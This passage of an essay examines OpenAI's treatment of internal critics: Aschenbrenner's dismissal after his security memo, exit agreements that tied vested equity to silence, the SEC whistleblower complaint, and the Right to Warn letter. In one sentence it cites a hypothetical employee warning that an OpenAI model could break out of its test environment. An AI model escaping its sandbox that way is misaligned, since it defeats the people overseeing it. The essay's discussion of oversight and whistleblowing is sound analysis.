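The obvious comparison for the memo's author is Izmailov, whom OpenAI also dismissed for alleged leaking at about the same time. There is no public sign that Izmailov had written to directors. If he had a clean record and had leaked something equally minor, that would suggest OpenAI was dismissing people for leaks alone, and that the memo may have played no part in its author's dismissal. But the details of Izmailov's case are not public. He had also spent time on the safety team, so the comparison would not reassure anyone who thinks OpenAI was getting rid of that team's members.

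Aschenbrenner says OpenAI promoted him a few months before dismissing him, and that Sutskever warmly supported the promotion. He did not tell Patel whether it came before or after the HR warning. If it came after, leadership was apparently willing to reward him despite the memo, which makes it less likely that managers had been waiting for a chance to remove him. If it came before, it shows only that the company had thought well of his work.

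The memo and the document may also not have mattered much. Aschenbrenner had pressed leadership to keep its public commitments and had asked whether the company should be building AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He told Patel that OpenAI could reasonably have parted with him over such disagreements. Managers tired of arguing with him could have used the document as grounds for dismissal and the warning as support.

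My guess is that the memo played some part. His account is specific and includes unflattering details about himself, and OpenAI has had plenty of time to deny that it warned him. The leak he describes also seems too minor to explain a dismissal by itself, but that is his own description, given to a friendly interviewer while he was promoting an investment firm and a long essay on AGI. His refusal to sign an exit agreement, which meant giving up nearly $1 million in equity, suggests he badly wanted to be free to talk, but it does not make his account more accurate.

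It is even harder to say whether OpenAI would have dismissed him without the memo. Outsiders have similar trouble judging its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. OpenAI attributed that dismissal to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### What the board did with the memo

"Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," Aschenbrenner told Patel. He seems to have heard this second-hand, and it is the only public description of the directors' response. If it is true, going directly to the board worked in one important respect, because directors read a junior employee's warning and raised it with the people who could fix the problem.

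It may also have been what got him into trouble. Some members of leadership had already read the memo, so they could easily have guessed who had prompted the directors' questions. The directors could have asked for a general briefing on security after the incident, without mentioning the memo. It is not known whether they tried anything like that, or whether they ever heard about the HR warning.

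The directors who received the memo may not have been able to help him later. If he sent it before the November 2023 crisis, most of the directors he could have written to had left the board by the time OpenAI dismissed him. Altman had rejoined the board the month before the dismissal.

Patel offered a possible defence of OpenAI, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. But Aschenbrenner had already shown the memo to members of leadership, and he went to the directors only after an incident made him more worried. Patel also found it odd for HR to treat the board as an adversary when the board is supposed to make sure that the company pursues its mission. A company can reasonably ask staff to try their managers first, but punishing someone who did that and then told the directors is much harder to defend.

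OpenAI strengthened its oversight of security in the following months. The Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies already locking down their technical operations. By then Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, had joined the board and its new Safety and Security Committee. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* describes the appointment as partly meant to protect ChatGPT from cyberthreats.

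There is no public evidence that the memo caused any of this. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI would also have had reason enough to protect its models better as they became more valuable. The memo might have sped things up if the directors pressed leadership, as Aschenbrenner believes they did, but only the directors and the executives they spoke to would know.

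## Exit agreements that tied earned equity to silence

Aschenbrenner refused to sign an exit agreement when OpenAI dismissed him, though most people who had left the company before him signed one. OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company and not to tell anyone about the agreement. That secrecy helps explain why a provision dating from 2019 stayed out of the news for about five years.

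Kelsey Piper of Vox made the practice public in two reports, on 17 and 22 May 2024. The second report included many of the documents.

### What departing staff had to sign

Startup employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity, and they tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already received. OpenAI employees' equity came as units that gave the holder a share of future profits, not as ordinary stock.

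A departing employee received a letter from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. Under its terms, anyone with vested units had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep them. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. According to Piper's first report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), OpenAI's version also barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging the nondisclosure terms. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

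Employers usually pay for a promise like this, for example with extra salary. OpenAI offered people only the equity they had already earned. thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner's offer was a bit better in this respect, because his equity had not yet vested.

The deadlines were also tight. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the long, complicated documents expired after seven days, although the letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". It warned another, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

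Most people gave in and signed. When one former employee declined and went to a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents that instead threatened to bar him from future share sales unless he signed. This was almost as serious, because OpenAI was a private company and staff could sell their units only in tender offers, occasional sales that the company organises. Units that the owner can never sell are worth little unless the company starts paying out profits.

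OpenAI took its authority for this from the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles staff equity. Besides the 60-day rule, the papers let OpenAI reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Former employees said they had to file a tax form valuing each grant of units at $0, and some asked whether they could lose their equity for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

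### Criticism and secrets

A nondisparagement clause restricts criticism even when it relies entirely on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement protects secrets, whether they make the company look good or bad. OpenAI staff take on confidentiality obligations when they join, and these continue after they leave.

| What a former employee might say in public | Nondisparagement clause | Confidentiality agreement |
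|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published safety plan is too weak | Forbids it | Allows it |
| An unreleased OpenAI model is impressively good at chemistry | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Managers ignored a worrying internal test result | Forbids it | Forbids it |

Confidentiality is much easier to justify than a ban on criticism, since competitors and thieves could use confidential information. A ban on criticism protects only the company's reputation, and outsiders need to know whether OpenAI deserves its reputation on safety.

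Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought confidentiality was a bigger obstacle to speaking out than the ban on criticism. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, she pointed out that a confidentiality agreement already prevents any criticism based on what someone saw inside. She also thought researchers feared informal punishments, such as a company becoming less willing to work with them or making life harder for their friends there. She did not recall worrying about the financial penalties, and had assumed the ban didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism.

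For a former employee who wanted to write to a director, the confidentiality terms were less of an obstacle than the ban on criticism. Directors can see the company's secrets anyway, but the purpose of such a letter is to criticize. OpenAI would have struggled to justify punishing someone for writing privately to its own board, and a court might well have refused to allow it. But a former employee who relied on that would have been risking their equity.

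### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo says Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. He estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose it in 60 days if he refused to sign.

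If he had signed, he could not have said publicly, as he did that June, that OpenAI had never made the shift towards safety research he had hoped for. He could not have explained his silence either, so people might have assumed he had no complaints. He wrote at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, but he and his wife decided that being free to speak later was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision.

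Most people would be unwilling to give up their equity to criticize the company, and even a small chance of losing it can keep someone quiet. Suppose a person with $2 million in vested units has signed the agreement and now wants to publish a critical article. If they think there is only a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel their equity, their expected loss from publishing is still $100,000.

That figure understates the problem for someone with most of their savings in one company. If the equity is 85% of the family's wealth, the family has about $2.35 million in total and would have about $350,000 left if it lost the equity. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts about equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a 5% chance of losing the equity is as bad as a certain loss of about $213,000, and a 1% chance is as bad as a certain loss of about $44,000.

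Meanwhile, the writer gains very little from the article, since most of the benefit goes to the public or to directors who learn from it. So people could stay silent about things they thought others should know, even if they strongly doubted that OpenAI would carry out the threat.

### Whether OpenAI would have cancelled anyone's equity

OpenAI told CNBC (2024), "We have not and never will take away vested equity," and said this applied even to people who had not signed the exit agreement. None of the former employees in these reports describes OpenAI canceling vested equity.

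One critic, commenting under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, argues that OpenAI's integrity depends on whether it threatened to take people's equity, not on whether it took any.

The critics are mostly right, because a threat that worked would also leave a record of no cancellations. If nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet, a company has no reason to cancel anyone's equity. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign didn't test the threat, because OpenAI gave up the power to cancel on 23 May, and the 60 days after his April resignation would have ended on 31 May at the earliest. His lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, has since written that OpenAI restored Kokotajlo's equity.

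The clean record might have reassured departing staff if they had known about it. But the agreement made it hard for them to share experiences with people who had already left, and OpenAI was telling them that their equity was at risk.

### Altman's apology and what he knew

Altman responded on X on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the provision should never have been in any OpenAI document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said a team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and offered to help any former employee who was worried about an old agreement.

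Kwon acknowledged in a message to staff, which leaked to Vox, that the provision dated from 2019. He said his team had caught it about a month earlier, and he accepted responsibility for the delay. Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then answered questions at a company meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

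Piper's second report, published that day, made the apologies harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Kwon had signed the letter containing the 60-day rule, and Lightcap had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, though Kwon apologised for the distress.

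Altman's signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know about OpenAI's power over staff equity. He may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long legal documents. The signature is even weaker evidence that he knew his staff were using the power to obtain promises of silence, which may be what he meant by "this was happening".

The evidence against Kwon's version is stronger. The letter he signed stated the 60-day rule plainly, so it is hard to see what his team could have discovered in the spring of 2024. He might have meant that nobody had thought about how the rule combined with the ban on criticism. If so, OpenAI's senior managers had given surprisingly little thought to what they were asking people to sign.

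Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 declaration for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the clause (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Futurism reports that Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting that he hadn't known about the clause, and that Vox then published documents with his signature.

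Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman. His declaration helps establish what Altman told staff, but its claims about what Altman knew seem to rest on signatures that Vox had already published. The judge declined to accept the former employees' brief, finding that its factual assertions did not help with the legal issues before her.

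### Who was released, and from what

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the clause. The stated exception was for people whose clauses were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

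Piper believed this exception covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. That would make Sutskever, who had written the memo about Altman, one of the few people OpenAI did not release.

Some people doubted that the release was as broad as OpenAI claimed, because anyone still under the agreement could not have said so. Piper had fairly good evidence that it was. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have let OpenAI single them out. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received the release message. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive it, but human resources reliably released them if they asked.

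The wording of the releases was less reassuring. William Saunders, the former employee who later testified to the Senate about OpenAI's security, quoted a message in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". thezvi notes that a company can change its intentions. Barnes received an e-mail releasing her only from the bans on disparaging the company and on soliciting, which typically means recruiting its staff. She wasn't sure the e-mail had legal force, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. She had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

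OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, from the ban on criticizing the company, but not from the ban on revealing that the first ban had existed. He felt unable to announce that he was free to speak until he had written to human resources and got permission.

In practice, OpenAI would have found it very hard to act against a critic after making these promises in public. The remaining uncertainty probably mattered most to cautious people and those who still held a lot of equity.

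### What the agreements could keep from the board

Former employees have seen how the company works, and they can often speak more freely than other witnesses because managers can no longer dismiss them or block their promotion. Some have grudges, and their knowledge goes out of date, but directors can allow for both. OpenAI's exit agreements took away much of this freedom when employees left.

The agreements may also explain why the November 2023 letter was unsigned. If its writers really were former employees, signing it could have cost them their equity. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, wondered at the time why so few current and former staff were explaining what had gone wrong. He attributed their silence mainly to social pressure, but after the Vox reports he thought the agreements had probably mattered more. Barnes's account suggests that this wasn't true of everyone.

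The directors could have addressed this in 2023, for example by inviting former staff to talk to the board's lawyers, with a written promise that OpenAI would not treat anything they said as a breach. There is no public sign that they did, or that they knew the terms existed. Sam Altman, who had signed the equity papers, was a director again by the time of the Vox reports.

The agreements also affected current employees, once they knew what they could lose by leaving. The most worrying term for them was probably OpenAI's power to cancel the vested equity of people it dismissed. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, wrote that agreements staff signed on joining allowed this if the dismissal was for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He credited OpenAI for having recently withdrawn that clause.

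Under the old terms, an employee thinking of sending a sensitive document to a director had to consider what would happen if managers called it a leak. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for four years might have lost several million dollars along with their job. The threat was therefore greatest for long-serving staff, who were also likely to know the most.

The agreements also damaged trust in the company. An employee who resigned in June 2024 wrote on OpenAI's internal Slack that, after hearing leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken". Others asked whether OpenAI would still exclude people from share sales. The company had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as current employees, but in at least two tender offers former employees could sell no more than $2 million in shares, while current employees could sell up to $10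 million.

OpenAI changed this later in June. CNBC reported that current and former staff would have the same limit, that people who had joined competitors could take part, and that OpenAI would not use its power to buy back units at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. These changes removed most of the financial pressure that Piper had described, but in July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about other terms in OpenAI's contracts.

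## Contract terms that could stop reports to regulators: the 2024 complaint

The Vox reports were about people who wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. In June 2024 one or more whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's contracts could also stop staff from reporting the company to the government. The SEC enforces the laws on selling shares and other investments.

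On 1 July the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the agency's chair. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to The Washington Post, which made it public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

### Rule 21F-17

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not punish or prevent. Whether a report qualifies depends on who receives it and what it is about. For example, the law may protect an employee who tells a government agency something but not one who tells a journalist the same thing.

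Much of the protection for reports to the SEC comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010. The act set up a programme that pays people who volunteer original information if it leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, as Kramer Levin's *SEC whistleblower protection rule not restricted to employee whistleblowers* explains. The act also gives whistleblowers confidentiality and the right to sue an employer that retaliates.

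The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 to stop companies from undermining its whistleblower programme. Under the rule, "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule, except for some information that lawyers hold about their clients. If an employee or director has contacted the SEC, its staff can talk to that person without asking the company's lawyers.

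The rule covers only possible securities violations, and many dangers from AI don't involve one. The day before its story on the letter, the Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. To get the rule's protection for a report about those tests, an employee would probably have had to connect them to something OpenAI had told its investors.

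OpenAI had no listed shares in 2024 and filed confidentially for a stock market listing only in June 2026, as reported in Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. But the words "no person" are not limited to listed companies, and a private company can also break securities law by misleading its investors.

The SEC had already used the rule against a private company. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, agreed to pay $225,000 over its separation agreements. An SEC regional director said in the announcement that both private and public companies must not discourage staff from talking to the SEC (SEC, 2023).

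### What the whistleblowers alleged

*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by Kohn's law firm, KKC, lists four alleged violations. The complaint is confidential, and the letter gives each violation only a line or so. Outsiders therefore can't compare the allegations with the wording of the contracts the whistleblowers gave the SEC, but they can compare them with terms the SEC has penalised elsewhere.

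**Nondisparagement without an exception for the SEC.** The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's bans on criticism did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC. Nearly any such report makes a company look bad, so someone who had signed a ban with no exception could reasonably think it covered these reports too. The rule forbids companies to impede reports, and threatening people with the loss of money for making one is an obvious way to impede them.

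NeuStar, a technology company in Virginia, agreed to pay $180,000 over a similar clause, according to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016). At least 246 departing employees had signed it, and anyone who broke it could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. The SEC found that the clause had discouraged at least one of them from talking to the agency.

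NeuStar's wording explicitly forbade disparaging the company to the SEC, which was more blatant than what the whistleblowers alleged. But many OpenAI employees had far more to lose than severance pay, because the company was threatening their vested equity.

OpenAI also allegedly required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Asking for consent would reveal that an employee was considering reporting the company, which could then refuse or look for a reason to dismiss them. The rule protects direct communication with the SEC, so a company can't require employees to ask first.

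The SEC brought its first case over restrictive wording in confidentiality agreements against KBR, an engineering company in Houston. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could fire them for discussing the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. It agreed to pay $130,000. SEC (2015) acknowledged that KBR had apparently not stopped anyone from contacting the agency, but held that the warning could have discouraged people from doing so.

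Brink's, the security company, agreed to pay $400,000 in 2022 for requiring staff to get written approval before disclosing confidential information to any third party. According to SEC (2022), Brink's responded to the agency's first case by making its own agreement harsher, adding damages of $75,000 for a breach. It later added whistleblower protections to its executives' severance agreement, but kept the restrictive terms for ordinary employees for another two years.

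Kohn told The Washington Post that OpenAI's agreements also threatened staff with prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities. If so, OpenAI's terms were more frightening than KBR's, which threatened only people's jobs. OpenAI had defended its equity terms by saying that it never carried out the threat in them. That defence would not have worked here, because the SEC penalises the wording whether or not a company acts on it.

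The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI made employees waive any payment from the SEC's whistleblower programme. Employees who sign such a waiver can still report, but they have much less incentive to do so. Whistleblowers often risk their careers, and an award may be the only compensation they can hope for. The SEC therefore treats a waiver as an obstacle to reporting even if the contract explicitly allows reports.

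*Think Because You Are a Private Company* quotes one example, Monolith's agreement, which told employees that they could file a claim with any government agency but had them waive the right to recover money from the agency's action. In September 2024, two months after the OpenAI letter became public, seven companies agreed to pay a combined total of more than $3 million in cases that all involved such waivers, according to *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

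The whistleblowers also objected that staff had to keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements broke securities law. This secrecy makes problems with a contract harder to report, because staff can't show it to anyone. Their letter cited J.P. Morgan Securities, which agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million over agreements that clients had to keep secret. That penalty was much larger than the others, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI might have paid because it concerned a bank's clients.

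The whistleblowers called OpenAI's terms illegal, and the SEC's record suggests that it would have agreed if they described the terms accurately. But companies usually settle these cases without admitting or denying the findings, and Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that no court has yet decided whether such wording impedes whistleblowers. Some lawyers also doubt that the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule, although The National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) reports a New York federal court decision that rejected their view.

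### What they asked for and how OpenAI answered

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to do four things:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contained a nondisclosure clause;
- make it tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC, confidentially and anonymously;
- fine it for each improper agreement;
- make it undo the "chilling effect" of its past practices.

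The fines would probably have mattered least. In May 2026, the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over award waivers that about 148 departing employees had signed, or about $1,000 per agreement (SEC, *In re Foot Locker*, 2026). At that rate, a thousand improper agreements would have cost OpenAI about $1 million, half of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose by refusing to sign.

Telling people about their rights could have done more good, because an unlawful clause can keep someone quiet for years if they don't know it is unlawful. KBR, NeuStar and Brink's agreed to try to contact people who had signed, and Monolith had done so before it settled.

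OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post, "Our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures." She added that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. That change dealt with the first allegation, at least for people who left afterward. She did not mention the consent requirement or the award waivers.

A policy that allows reports is also less reassuring to an employee who has signed a contract that forbids them. The employee might well follow the contract, since only the contract carries penalties.

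Jason Kwon gave a fuller answer on 31 July in a letter to five senators who had written to OpenAI earlier that month. In passages quoted by the Office of Senator Warren (2024), he wrote that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any national, federal, state or local government agency. He also wrote that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement terms of all current and former employees, told them in May, and sent a follow-up and updated its documents in July.

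This went further than OpenAI's announcement in May, which made an exception for people with mutual clauses. Either the company had since released those people too, or Kwon was being imprecise. The quoted passages don't show whether OpenAI had also told former staff that they could report to the SEC without its consent and keep any award.

### Questions from Congress

Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has complained about restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's twice in July and requested records. In the letter, Grassley (2024) asked three questions, with answers due by 15 August:

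- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, what did they want to disclose, and had OpenAI allowed it?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis, and with what outcome?

The question about permission was a good one because the answer could have shown whether OpenAI used the consent requirement in practice. But a low number would have been hard to interpret, because staff might have had nothing to report, gone to the authorities without asking, or been afraid to ask.

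Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, wrote a week later and set a deadline of 22 August. They used several of their questions to test what Kwon had said in his letter. They asked for copies of the May and July messages to staff, the updated documents, and every version of the handbook since January 2022. They also asked whether the handbook or the employment agreement would take precedence if the two conflicted, which was the obvious weakness in OpenAI's answer to the whistleblowers.

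Warren and Trahan asked how OpenAI made decisions on safety. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 before the safety board approved it, and they wanted a list of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures. They asked who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. They also asked whether the board's Audit Committee had investigated Altman's conflicts of interest, or required him to sell any investments or stay out of any decisions.

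It is not clear whether OpenAI answered either letter. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Whether the SEC acted

There is no public sign that the SEC has penalised OpenAI over these contracts. Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but the response may have been anything from an acknowledgement to an interview. The Post could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the agency did not reply to the newspaper's questions.

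Kohn's letter relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Paul Atkins has replaced Gensler as SEC chair. But Rule 21F-17 does not depend on the order, and the Foot Locker case suggests that Atkins's SEC still enforces the rule. Troutman describes the case as the first such action under Atkins. If so, the SEC brought no public case against OpenAI under the rule between Atkins's arrival and May 2026.

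The SEC may have looked at the contracts and decided that OpenAI's changes were enough. That would be slightly surprising, because Foot Locker had removed its waivers before the agency contacted it and still had to pay. An investigation could also still be under way. The SEC announced its settlement with Brink's more than three years after Brink's stopped using the restrictive wording, and OpenAI changed its exit paperwork only in May 2024. The agency could also have closed an investigation without announcing it.

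### What the complaint meant for the board

None of the four allegations concerns the directors. Rule 21F-17 protects people who talk to SEC staff, so a contract that only forbade employees to write to a director would not violate it. The complaint isn't evidence that OpenAI stopped anyone from writing to a director. It also doesn't show whether the directors knew what was in the contracts. Altman had signed the documents underlying the equity terms, but the employment agreements were separate.

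The alleged terms could still have kept information from the board. A company's lawyers would normally tell the directors about a serious SEC investigation, so a concern reported to the SEC can reach the board even if managers would rather ignore it. If employees had to ask OpenAI's permission before going to the SEC, managers could have learned of a concern, and perhaps suppressed it, before the agency or the directors heard of it.

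Kwon had told the senators about the Integrity Line, a hotline he said OpenAI introduced in March 2024, a month earlier than the date in its later policy. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many of those OpenAI had escalated to the board. The passages they quote from Kwon's letter contain no figures.

Those two numbers would have given outsiders a first idea of how much the directors heard from staff, though a small share of reports reaching the board would not necessarily be a bad sign. If 5 out of 100 reports reached the board, the other 95 might have been routine complaints, or they might have included the most serious one. Warren and Trahan also asked what had happened to the reports and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone for making one. The company could have answered that last question reliably only for people who had given their names.

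## Anonymous reporting to the board: the Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, regulators and outside experts. They also wanted staff to be free to go public if no such process existed or it failed.

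Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that helps staff of AI companies raise concerns.

### Who signed

| Employer | Current employees | Former employees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Four, all anonymous | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler and two anonymous |
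| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda | Ramana Kumar |

Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, which is the most likely explanation. Four people are a small share of OpenAI's staff, as thezvi points out, so it is hard to tell from them how most employees felt. Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name, wrote that he had nothing to warn about there or at Anthropic, his former employer. He wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

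The November 2023 letter was unsigned, so OpenAI's directors could not tell whether its writers had ever worked there. The Right to Warn letter had seven named signers, who presumably knew who the six anonymous signers were.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories argued that AI companies had information outsiders lacked about what their models could do, how well their safeguards worked, and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. OpenAI, where a nonprofit board oversaw a business, was the obvious example of such a structure.

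That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Whistleblower law also offered little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories had in mind were not yet regulated.

In an example that thezvi reproduces, Hilton said he thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was well drafted, but that commercial pressure could leave the teams applying it too little time to finish their work. An employee who saw the company fail to follow the framework would have had nobody to tell but the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, also concludes that releasing a model without following the developer's own safety policy can be dangerous without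 breaking any law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that much of this gap remains. It describes a hypothetical employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, and who warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. California now protects some warnings about catastrophic risks, and a bill in Congress would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

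The letter also drew criticism for revealing little. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the charges as thin, but notes that the signatories' agreements with their employers could explain why. If so, the signatories were constrained by the kind of agreement the letter objected to.

### The four principles

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains that each principle covers a different type of information. He counts as trade secrets and intellectual property only information that could help another organisation copy a system and put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Confidential information includes anything about the company that is not public, such as an internal argument over whether a test was good enough.

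| The company would commit to | Information covered | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. A verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise |
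| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes have failed | Any confidential information related to a concern | The public |

The anonymous process is the most important of these for OpenAI's directors. The signatories wanted reports to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and Saunders explains that all three should get each report at the same time. If only the company received it, executives could play down the problem to protect the company's reputation. The outside recipients could judge the report without that conflict of interest, and directors would know that someone else had read it.

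Saunders describes a good process for anonymous reporting at an imaginary company, AICorp. An employee's report goes anonymously to every director, to a regulator if the subject is within its remit, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory powers. In his bad version, AICorp has a phone line to a single director, who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing.

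Saunders does not discuss a drawback of sending reports to every director. Altman was on OpenAI's board in June 2024, so he would have received any report about his own decisions. A better rule would exclude any director the report concerns, though someone else would have to apply it.

The independent organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, but it could still warn the public in general terms. Saunders suggests it might announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. People would take such a warning seriously only if the organisation had a strong reputation and did not depend on the company for money.

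### What makes anonymity verifiable

Anonymity is verifiable if the person reporting can check that the channel does not reveal their name, without trusting the company's word. This is stronger than two other protections that companies often offer.

| Protection | Who could learn the name | What the reporter depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Whoever takes the report already knows it | That person's discretion |
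| A promise not to look | Anyone who can read the system's records | The company keeping its promise |
| Verifiable anonymity | Nobody, from the channel alone | A design that the reporter, or an expert they trust, can test |

When reporting is confidential, the investigator knows the reporter's name and can ask follow-up questions and watch for retaliation. But the investigator may gossip, change jobs or come under pressure from an executive. After an embarrassing report, a new manager could break even a sincere promise not to look up the reporter's name, and the reporter might never find out.

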